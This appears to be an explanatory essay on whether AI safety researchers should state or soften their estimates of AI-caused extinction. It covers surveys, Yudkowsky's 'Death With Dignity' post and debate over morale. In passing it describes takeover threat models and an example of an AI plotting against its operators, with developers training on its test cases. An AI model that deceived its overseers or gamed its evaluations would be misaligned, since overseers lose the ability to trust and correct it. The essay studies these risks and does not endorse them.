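# Should AI safety researchers state their full pessimism or soften it for morale and effect?

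## What exactly is in dispute?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of them think advanced AI will probably kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. They disagree about how openly to say so. One side wants researchers to state their views in full. The other prefers a milder message because it fears that grim talk makes colleagues give up, puts newcomers off and gives officials a reason to stop listening.

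In a beginners' thread on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, a newcomer asked whether to compromise on truth and play down their concern if that made others care more, for example by telling strangers they were "mildly concerned". One reply was that it hardly matters what most people hear, because a few specialists work on the problem full time and telling your mother-in-law that the world is doomed doesn't help them. Someone objected that politicians care more when the public does, and that people ought to have some say in their future. The two sides had different listeners in mind, and neither settled what would count as compromising on truth.

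### What a p(doom) figure measures

Researchers often express their pessimism as p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People differ on which outcomes they count. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) counts only extinction. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose control. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents give refers to extinction alone, and that the share may be low.

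That difference can change the estimate more than fivefold. The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity at 2.1%, and the chance of AI-caused extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%.

Forecasts also get repeated with different dates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes those words and then restates them as a forecast for 2030. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by 2036, a decade after Hubinger's post,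 would mean about 1% a year, compared with about 2.4% a year for a 10% chance by the end of 2030.

Estimates of extinction risk can also differ in what they assume will happen in the meantime. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes it hard to tell whether Williams is more pessimistic than Irving. Someone who gives 70% without regulation and 10% with it, and who thinks regulation has an even chance of arriving, has an overall estimate of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, which is below Irving's. Similarly, a reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust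 on AI Doom?* suggested that some forecasts may be low because the forecaster expects governments to step in.

Others estimate the chance of doom on the condition that the technology is built. *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives this year from the probability that doom follows if it does. The post puts neither above 10%. Together these imply at most a 1% chance of doom from AGI built this year. Someone who hears only "10%" can't tell which probability is meant.

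### The spread of current estimates

AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median answer to the general question as 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean as 18.3%. According to the quartiles Hanania gives, a quarter of these researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its sample from publication venues where those companies now publish less.

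The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the outcome more strictly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe would be less terrible than extinction, since most people could survive it. But the definition also excludes futures in which AI systems hold power permanently but few people die, which AI Impacts would count. The two medians of 10% therefore show less agreement than they seem to.

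Some groups give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5% and their median fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have raised the answers.

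Several other surveys address the subject without producing a p(doom). For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a list of statements. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least around a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and the survey's answers can't be converted into a probability. Field also cites individual estimates at the extremes, from 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher.

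The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. "Major risk" could mean almost anything. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, does define its worst category, "catastrophic", but a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to qualify, and humanity could absorb that many times over.

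### Five ways to speak about a 60% estimate

"Softening" covers several different acts, even when everyone agrees on what a number means. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 60% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 unless governments do more. Someone asks the researcher how worried to be.

| What the researcher does | What the researcher says | What a listener would infer |
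|---|---|---|
| Asserts a false number | "I'd put it at about 10%." | The researcher thinks the odds are nine to one in our favour. The real belief is three to two against. |
| Gives no number | "Nobody can put a figure on this." | Very little. The listener will probably keep whatever figure they had in mind already. |
| States a true but lesser concern | "I'm worried about deepfakes and cyberattacks." | These are the worst things the researcher expects. |
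| Changes the tone only | "About 60% by 2100 if governments do no more. So there's a real chance we come through, and work that could improve it." | The estimate is 60%, and effort is worthwhile. |
| States the full estimate | "About 60% by 2100 if governments do no more, mainly because nobody knows how to control systems smarter than we are." | The estimate is 60%, on a stated condition, for a reason the listener can go and examine. |

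Candour here means telling one's audience one's actual estimate and the main reasons for it. Softening means presenting the risk as lower, or the outlook as better, than one believes, whether through false statements, omission or emphasis. The false 10% is clearly softening. Talking about deepfakes can also be softening, even if every word is true, because the listener asked about the overall danger and came away thinking it was much smaller than the speaker believes. (Whether that amounts to lying is a separate argument.) The same answer would not mislead someone who had asked about elections.

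Researchers can also easily hide their pessimism by talking only about a lesser concern. Portfolio reports that 83% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A pessimist who talks only about deepfakes therefore sounds like most of the field, and listeners can't tell that anything has been left out.

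Framing here means changing the tone of a statement without changing its facts or probabilities. It can make a forecast sound more alarming or more reassuring. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The Irish Times ended its column on a similar forecast by cheerfully noting that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 are almost 90%. But a change of tone can also change the content. The hopeful researcher in the table claims that some work could improve the odds. If the researcher doesn't believe that, the sentence counts as softening, even if the 60% is accurate.

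Much of the dispute comes from people attacking one of these acts while their opponents defend another. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that senior people in the industry "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". That could mean stating a false number, making a true remark about a smaller risk, or just speaking calmly. A reader who takes it to mean speaking calmly, and thinks that harmless, will find the charge less serious than a reader who takes it to mean stating a false number, though the two may agree about ethics.

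### Colleagues, newcomers and everyone else

The case for softening depends on who is listening. Colleagues already know the main arguments, so the reason to soften for them is to keep them willing to work on a problem that a respected peer thinks is probably lost. But colleagues also use each other's estimates to decide what to work on. A researcher who privately believes the chance of catastrophe is 60% but tells the team 10% may keep the team cheerful and steer it towards projects that only make sense if the danger is small.

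Newcomers are deciding whether to work on AI safety at all, and a high estimate of the risk could scare them off or be the reason they come. They are also badly placed to check the estimate, even if they have years of experience in AI. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence, one of the standard reasons for pessimism, is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Someone who doesn't know the reasons and hears only "60%" has to take the speaker's word for it.

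With officials and the public, the argument is about credibility and political effect. Advocates of a softer message worry about the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without others dismissing them as extreme. They tend to assume that the audience starts out less worried than the speaker, which isn't always true. The Harvard audience began at around 50%, so a researcher who softened 60% to 10% would have reassured them. The public also gets most of its estimates through the press, where a summary can give a different date from the article beneath it, as happened with Hubinger's "next decade".

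There are five main positions. Advocates of full candour think researchers should share their real estimates and reasons, however bleak. The best-known example is "Death With Dignity", an April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those who put morale first reply that despair spreads, and that people with influence over the field should speak more hopefully than they feel. Political pragmatists would hold back talk of extinction and ask officials for smaller steps on nearer-term harms. Others would keep every fact and number and change only the delivery, mainly by pairing the threat with something the listener can do. Still others think giving numbers is a mistake, and would have researchers describe the dangers and evidence without them.

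### Why some people refuse to give a number

The most common reason is false precision. Shendruk objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and that people's desires influence what they predict. In her book, she takes the huge spread of forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless".

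Some experimental evidence supports this. The AI Impacts FAQ describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. If a change of format can move an answer from several per cent to several millionths of one per cent, it is hard to say which figure a person really believes. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, the effect has been found only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who haven't.

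Other objections concern what the question assumes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans. Giving a number can also signal membership in a group. Field notes that the online argument has turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Listeners may therefore assign a person who says 60% to a camp before hearing any reasons, and people inside a camp may feel some pressure to keep their numbers close to their friends'.

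AI Impacts responds that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already acting on some view of its harms and benefits. It adds that the rough guesses of many informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes the decision. This seems like a good reason to collect estimates, but not to treat 10% as a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but also that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable.

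Researchers can decline to give a probability without softening their warning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no percentage when he warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) is just as blunt, warning that without a change of course AI will surpass human intelligence in roughly five years, and humanity could lose all power and go extinct. Where others give odds, Yudkowsky says flatly that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies.

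So the missing number matters less than the impression the speaker leaves. The researcher in the table could say, "I don't trust any figure here, but I think it's more likely than not that this ends in disaster," and the listener would understand the situation well enough. The same researcher would be softening if they told a minister that nobody can put a figure on the risk, knowing the minister would take this to mean the risk is small.

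## Why did Yudkowsky publish his despair in 2022?

Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" to LessWrong on 1 April 2022, but he had reached its bleak conclusion by September 2021. Since that November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been publishing transcripts in which he defended it. In the post, he added advice on how to keep working while believing it and argued for discussing it openly.

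### The conversations of late 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chatroom from invited guests, most of whom stayed anonymous. One asked how he would reassign the researchers the group could influence. He replied that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only prepare for a miracle, which probably meant "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". By "mainline" he meant the course of events he thought most likely.

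"Miracle" was hyperbole for a surprise that showed Yudkowsky was wrong about the problem in some helpful way, as MIRI explains in its index of the conversations. He didn't think any particular surprise was likely enough to bet on, so he favoured preparations that would help in many situations, such as building a trusted team that could run large AI experiments without publishing them.

His gloom was mainly about alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its makers intend. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another company to follow about a year later. Within another couple of years, Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would have it too. Even if the first few groups held back, somebody would eventually run a system too powerful to control. He also dismissed most safety research as "fake or pointless or predictable",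 and thought more money would just buy more of it.

Yudkowsky was not yet keen to alarm the public. When a guest suggested stirring up fear of AI research, he doubted that a delay of a few months or years would be worth the lost goodwill. Frightened voters might also lead officials to decide their own country had to build AGI first. He also accepted one version of the morale argument. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, had reminded him that gloom about cooperation between AI companies can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky therefore added a preface to the transcript, saying he thought some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

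A longer series of debates began the same month. Ngo and Yudkowsky opened it on Discord, a chat service, with MIRI's executive director Nate Soares moderating. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an online index of the series, also lists Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Paul Christiano. Several of them disagreed with Yudkowsky at length. Christiano, for example, expected AI's impact to grow gradually and fairly predictably, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. MIRI published the logs almost unedited. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) closed the series on 2 March, a month before the post.

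Yudkowsky often mentions dignity in these logs, and *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects the examples. In one, he ranks the ways a developer might mishandle an AI that is plotting against its operators. Training the system on the cases meant to test it is undignified. Watching it fail the test and carrying on anyway is worse, and never having thought of testing it is worse still. Dignity in this sense is close to competence and has little to do with dying calmly.

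### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky began "Death With Dignity" by declaring that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". He wrote that MIRI had failed and that Christiano's proposals had no chance of working in time. He thought Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks might, at best, let someone at DeepMind warn that a system seemed to be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do about it, learn that nobody knew, and continue because their rivals were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

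Yudkowsky wrote that people find it hard to keep fighting when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about a goal but see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, instead of whatever would give them the best chance. Ideally they would change their psychology, but that is very hard.

Yudkowsky's solution was to replace the goal of saving the world, which nobody can count on achieving, with that of making humanity's attempt a little less feeble. Many people can help with that, and they can succeed even if everyone dies. For example, if researchers manage to warn a company and its managers find plausible reasons to ignore them, humanity has still done better than if nobody had looked for the danger.

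When an imaginary questioner asked whether dignity meant accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be ridiculous," because giving up would not improve the odds. But he also said that he had partly burned himself out when survival looked closer to 50%, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He defended this by saying that effort matters most when the odds are close to even. He offered no evidence beyond experience that the new target would keep people working, and his own case is poor evidence for it.

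### Counting dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds exactly one unit, or one bit. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival therefore earns humanity about one bit of dignity, however tiny the chance was. (When the chance is small, doubling the odds and doubling the probability come to almost the same thing.)

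Suppose the chance of survival starts at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999.

| Doublings of the odds | Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 2 : 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 5 | 32 : 999 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 8 | 256 : 999 | 20.4% | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% | 16.7 points |

Every doubling of the odds of survival earns the same dignity, although the first adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the tenth adds almost seventeen points. This scoring makes early work feel less pointless to someone who thinks the odds are terrible. Yudkowsky also thought he could slow down, because a doubling adds far less to the chance of survival when the odds are terrible than when they are near even.

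Ten doublings would give humanity a roughly even chance. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, suggesting that with enough dignity "maybe we won't die at all", but he told readers not to set their hearts on it. He expected a handful of projects to add a few doublings, and further bad news to make things look worse again.

The measure also lets optimists and pessimists agree on how much progress has been made. One commenter compared them to two survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land lies to the west and disagree about how far away it is, but can agree on how far they have swum. Another supposed that a big research success cut one person's estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first estimate falls by ten percentage points and the second by only one, but the gains are similar in log odds. The optimist's odds of survival rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.2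 bits, and Yudkowsky's rise from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of 1.0.

But maximising log odds can lead people to choose the wrong action. A commenter compared two plans. One gives a flat 0.5% chance of survival. The other is a gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or at 1%. Overall, the gamble gives (0.1% + 1%)/2 = 0.55%, so anyone who simply wants humanity to survive should take it. The average log odds point the other way:

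- flat 0.5%: −7.64 bits
- gamble: (−9.96 − 6.63)/2 = −8.30 bits

Someone maximising average log odds would choose the flat 0.5% and accept a lower chance of survival. Their choice also depends on when they calculate the score. If they treat the gamble as a single 0.55% chance, it scores −7.50 bits, which beats the flat 0.5%. Finding out which way the gamble went would then lower their expected score by 0.8 bits without making anyone less safe, so they would have a reason to avoid finding out, even though the post is about facing reality.

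Another commenter in the thread defended the measure by analogy with betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of ruin. Similarly, people facing very poor odds can pursue log-odds gains in the short run while still caring about the actual probability in the long run. The original commenter answered that anyone who expects a run of such gains should already have raised their estimate of survival. The analogy supports log odds as a reasonable rule of thumb for choosing what to work on next, but not as a final goal, which the defender hadn't proposed.

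### Warnings against wishful planning and lying

Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world who proposes to act as if it will work, because otherwise everybody dies. This has some merit, since work on a scheme only helps if the scheme can succeed. But he said people seldom stop at one convenient assumption, and each further one takes them deeper into a world that probably doesn't exist. Their schemes also take resources from work that would be useful in the real world. A commenter gave a grim example of this reasoning: if we cause a third world war, there will be a 2% chance of aligning AI.

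He also thought that any rescue would probably come from a surprise nobody had picked in advance, and that people could use it only if they had kept track of the real situation. This argument is more persuasive than his rule of thumb that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in such an unfamiliar field really has a 0% chance. Untested plans often fail for unforeseen reasons, but he didn't show that the discount should be nearly that large.

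He also warned against lying to keep people's spirits up. If good people lied whenever it seemed useful, he argued, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could no longer coordinate with others or with each other. If an unexpected opportunity then appeared, the people who had given false reassurance would have to convince everyone that the danger was real, and their listeners would have little reason to believe them.

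Yudkowsky compared lying to raise money or support with robbing a bank to help the poor. He argued that people who think the consequences favour the robbery have usually counted the money and overlooked the damage to banks, trust and the reputation of the cause. He also asked why anyone would break their ethical rules for a plan that wasn't going to save the world anyway. That question fits poorly with his own measure of dignity, by which a lie that raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as much as honest research with the same effect. To rule out such a lie by that measure, he would have to show that lying lowers the odds overall. His argument about trust could show that, but he gave no evidence of how much a reassuring lie would reduce trust.

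Yudkowsky was willing to manage how the message came across. His "dignity" framing gave people a different emotional goal without changing the forecast. When asked whether believers should run through the streets wailing, he advised them to have their breakdown in private or with a trusted friend, so that the public wouldn't associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions.

### Why speak plainly, and why then?

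The imaginary questioner also worried that fools might hear all this and do something desperate. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that it hadn't worked particularly well, and that there were no plans left for panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked about the danger despite the risk of panicking others.

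Allowing plain discussion is different from deliberately spreading fear, so this doesn't contradict what he had told the chatroom. But the argument that there is nothing left to disrupt only works for someone as pessimistic as he was. A researcher who puts the risk of doom at 20% probably thinks some existing plans are promising, and has more to lose if a panicked government or public disrupts them. That researcher would need the argument about trust to justify speaking plainly.

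Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, guessed in the comments that Yudkowsky published when he did because he and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier" and were less sure what would help. In Bensinger's view, they had therefore come to think that success was more likely if the wider community talked more candidly and produced more people who thought clearly about the problem. Their pessimism wasn't new. By one account, Soares had given a 5% chance of adequate safeguards in 2014, though he was more hopeful for a time afterwards. MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and it called candid, honest communication a good default.

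### Was it an April Fool's joke?

The April 1 date and the full title, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", both suggested a joke. The post ends with an exchange that Yudkowsky introduces as "an easy line of retreat" for people who might react badly. The questioner asks whether the post is a joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, before calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if things ever got that desperate. When the questioner expresses relief, Yudkowsky says that only they can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to work out what is true.

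Many readers couldn't tell what Yudkowsky meant. Bensinger posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, saying that the pessimism and the advice about motivation were sincere. Only the title and the answer about whether the post was a joke were jokes, and the post was not a preview of something Yudkowsky might say later. MIRI had not given up, and it didn't require its researchers to share his attitude or his forecast. When Bensinger surveyed people working on AI risk a year earlier, five MIRI researchers replied. Three put the risk at 66%, 70% and 70%, well short of certainty, and the other two put it at 96% and 98%.

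The "0%" wasn't literal either. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too low to estimate well, and low enough that a lot of progress could still leave it below 10%. That range is so wide that a reader who took every word seriously still wouldn't have known how bad Yudkowsky thought things were. Bensinger said he wouldn't believe it if Yudkowsky told him one in a billion, but that one in 100,000, though much lower than his own estimate, wouldn't make him think they were miscommunicating. Humanity would have to double its odds about ten times to get from one in 1,000 to even, about 17 times from one in 100,000, and about 30 times from one in a billion.

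Some readers complained that the joke answer was an odd way to defend honesty. One said that if Yudkowsky did believe things were this desperate and didn't clarify, they would count it as the kind of lie he had just argued against. Others replied that a false statement on 1 April deceives nobody, or that he had openly refused to say whether he was serious. Another defence was that he was colluding with readers who would rather not believe him.

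The complaint seems mostly right. Helping people believe the outlook is better than you think it is counts as softening, even when they are grateful for it. But a reader had to ignore most of a long and heartfelt post to be fooled, and right after the joke Yudkowsky tells readers to go by the truth. Bensinger's comment cleared up the remaining confusion, but only for those who found it among more than 500 comments.

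Candour also requires reasons, and the post gave few. One commenter said that Yudkowsky had been giving an extreme probability of doom without explaining what had changed his mind. Another asked him to break the estimate down, because they couldn't tell whether he expected AGI to arrive before any solution could, or thought alignment would stay unsolved even if thousands of people worked on it for 15 years. Bensinger pointed to the published conversations, which contain many of the reasons but are very long and hard for a newcomer to follow. He also warned against holding pessimists to a stricter standard than optimists, since high and low estimates are both claims about the world. The first commenter agreed, and said the problem was the missing explanation.

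### The split in the comments

The best-known objection came from a user called AI_WAIFU, whose reply began, "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU didn't dispute the odds, but argued that whatever they were, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, suspected that others would too, and thought the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU proposed thinking carefully, making a plan and getting to work instead.

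Yudkowsky and AI_WAIFU disagreed about framing, and both attitudes are compatible with giving everyone the same forecast. Bensinger said he loved both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people should try each attitude and keep whichever works for them. Another commenter proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the forecast just as bleak. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also objected to the "dignity" phrase as depressing and proposed the card player's expression in its title instead.

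Vaniver, another commenter, defended the post on different grounds. He argued that knowing the true state of a war may make people less keen to fight, but that lying to maintain morale makes little sense when the fight is intellectual. Telling people that alignment is easy might attract researchers, but it would also reassure AI developers that someone else was dealing with the danger. This is a good reason not to soften the facts, but it doesn't answer AI_WAIFU, who hadn't asked anyone to soften them.

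One reader said the post's many upvotes made them feel they were going crazy, and asked people to explain. A few said the post had calmed them or persuaded them to work on alignment. Someone else pointed out that people can upvote a post because it is useful to the discussion, even if they don't think its conclusions are right. Several readers liked parts of it but rejected the despair. One disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of the words but wanted to keep the log odds. Another didn't share Yudkowsky's certainty, and couldn't tell whether that was because he was overconfident or because they knew less than he did. Either way, they found it "really sane and healthy" to stop having to believe, or pretend, that everything would work out.

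## Does hearing high estimates demoralise people?

AI_WAIFU objected to "Death With Dignity" and predicted that people who took the post to heart would fight less hard. Many people who want pessimists to sound more hopeful make the broader prediction that people who hear high p(doom) estimates do less safety work, or do it worse. This prediction could be right or wrong whether or not the estimates are accurate.

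Hearing a high estimate could harm people in several ways, and one doesn't always lead to another. It can upset someone badly without changing how much they work. Someone else may feel fine but stop working long hours because they no longer see the point. Others may leave the field or never enter it. Distress matters for its own sake, but it supports the morale argument only if it changes what people do.

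A bleak forecast could also make people's work worse even if they stay highly motivated. In the comments on "Death With Dignity", one reader wanted to revisit plans that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that "a cornered rat should always fight." The same discussion included a proposal to give one researcher control of an electrode in a colleague's pleasure centres, along with free access to methamphetamine and LSD.

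### What readers said about themselves

Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, said in its comments that he had talked to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of how every plan would fail. Ladish was pretty sure the effect was real but didn't know how big it was. He thought Yudkowsky was great at finding flaws in other people's plans and that the field needed this, but that it did little to make anyone come up with new plans.

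Some readers of "Death With Dignity" described distress. One wrote that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and guessed that living with such thoughts hurts 10% to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly". The reader admitted knowing little about researchers' mental states, so the range is weak evidence. A climate activist replied that some members of their movement had become too depressed to act, and that this was now one of the main threats to its work.

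Other readers said the post had motivated them. One said that the post, together with a report on an alignment strategy they thought unworkable, had made them realise that "we actually have no idea what to do" and had finally convinced them to try to solve the problem. They set aside four days to think about it, but expected it to remain a hobby because they lived in Europe and didn't think any organisations there did this kind of work. A second reader said the post had convinced them they couldn't leave alignment to the experts, and that it hadn't discouraged them because Yudkowsky "is not a god".

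Both of these readers had apparently assumed that somebody competent was already handling the problem. A more reassuring post would have left them thinking so. For people like them, softening the message to protect morale would remove their main reason to help.

A high estimate can also put people off without making them despair. One commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and thought the community around Yudkowsky seemed like a cult. A more hopeful tone might have helped by making the warning more credible to him, rather than by improving his morale.

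These comments show that each reaction happens, but not which is most common, because people tend to comment when they feel strongly. The comments leave out readers who were indifferent, and any who gave up on the subject and had no reason to come back and say so. They also don't show whether the discouraged researcher recovered, or whether the new recruits were still involved a year later.

Even a full count of reactions wouldn't show whether bleak posts help or harm the field, because people contribute very different amounts. Suppose a post halves the output of two full-time researchers and inspires three readers to spend one day a week on alignment. It has encouraged more people than it discouraged, but the field has lost one full-time researcher's work and gained three-fifths of one. If one of the three later goes full time, the field gains more work than it lost. Both results assume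 that a new contributor's day is worth as much as a leading researcher's.

It is also hard to know what readers were reacting to. "Death With Dignity" combined a very high estimate with a dismissal of nearly all existing research, a slogan about dying and a lot of evident grief. Ladish's researcher complained about hearing that all plans would fail. Someone could hold the same p(doom) as Yudkowsky and still tell a colleague that their project was among the better ones.

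### Low morale at MIRI

MIRI's staff heard high estimates of AI risk more than anyone. When MIRI (2023) announced that Malo Bourgon had replaced Nate Soares as its head, Soares wrote that "morale has been low" in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths.

When a reader asked about this, Bourgon said that people at MIRI were pretty pessimistic on average, and that the situation had felt increasingly dire to most of them. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they once liked best and hadn't found new ones. Both showed their despair openly, and Bourgon thought it had been hard on the organisation to get so much of it from its chief executive and its founder at once. He hoped to do better at raising morale.

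Bourgon's testimony is stronger than an anonymous comment. He had run MIRI's daily operations for years, and he thought his colleagues' open despair had made things harder, even though he described them as rightly worried. But he didn't say how much of the low morale came from the despair and how much from the failed research. MIRI's researchers knew how their own projects were going, so cheerful bosses might have helped them a bit or might have struck them as dishonest.

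The reader who had asked wasn't satisfied, and argued that if organisations made better progress when their leaders expressed despair, we would call that good morale. They asked why MIRI thought it had found something better than the ordinary view that high morale is good for an organisation, and predicted that MIRI could only answer that despair reflected the true state of affairs. Someone else replied that optimists had kept failing to take in the arguments, so a few people had finally decided to be extremely blunt until the optimists understood.

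The critic seems right about staff. Bluntness may be necessary with outsiders who haven't absorbed the arguments, but MIRI's employees had absorbed them long ago. Soares could have informed his staff just as well by telling them what he thought of humanity's chances without looking miserable about it every day. Bourgon's account is therefore much stronger evidence against the way Soares expressed his pessimism than against stating the estimate.

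Soares also said that things had changed somewhat over the previous year or so, because growing awareness of AI had opened new social and political possibilities. MIRI still called the world's situation "generally very dire" in the same announcement. So the mood apparently lifted because people had something new to try, even though the leadership remained very pessimistic.

MIRI's next steps make it harder to say that pessimism reduces work. It moved its main focus from technical research to public communication and hired a manager for each. Someone who counts only alignment research would say that despair had deprived the field of some of MIRI's effort, while someone who thinks the research was making no progress would say that pessimism had put that effort to better use.

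### What happened when researchers read about the risk

Surveys can reach people who don't post comments. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested eight introductions to AI safety on about 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from authors at three major conferences. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

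The researchers preferred "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard ranked just above it. In their written answers, the researchers often said they disliked a focus on existential risk or an emphasis on fears. They also disliked philosophical approaches, and wanted empirical evidence and more from AI researchers.

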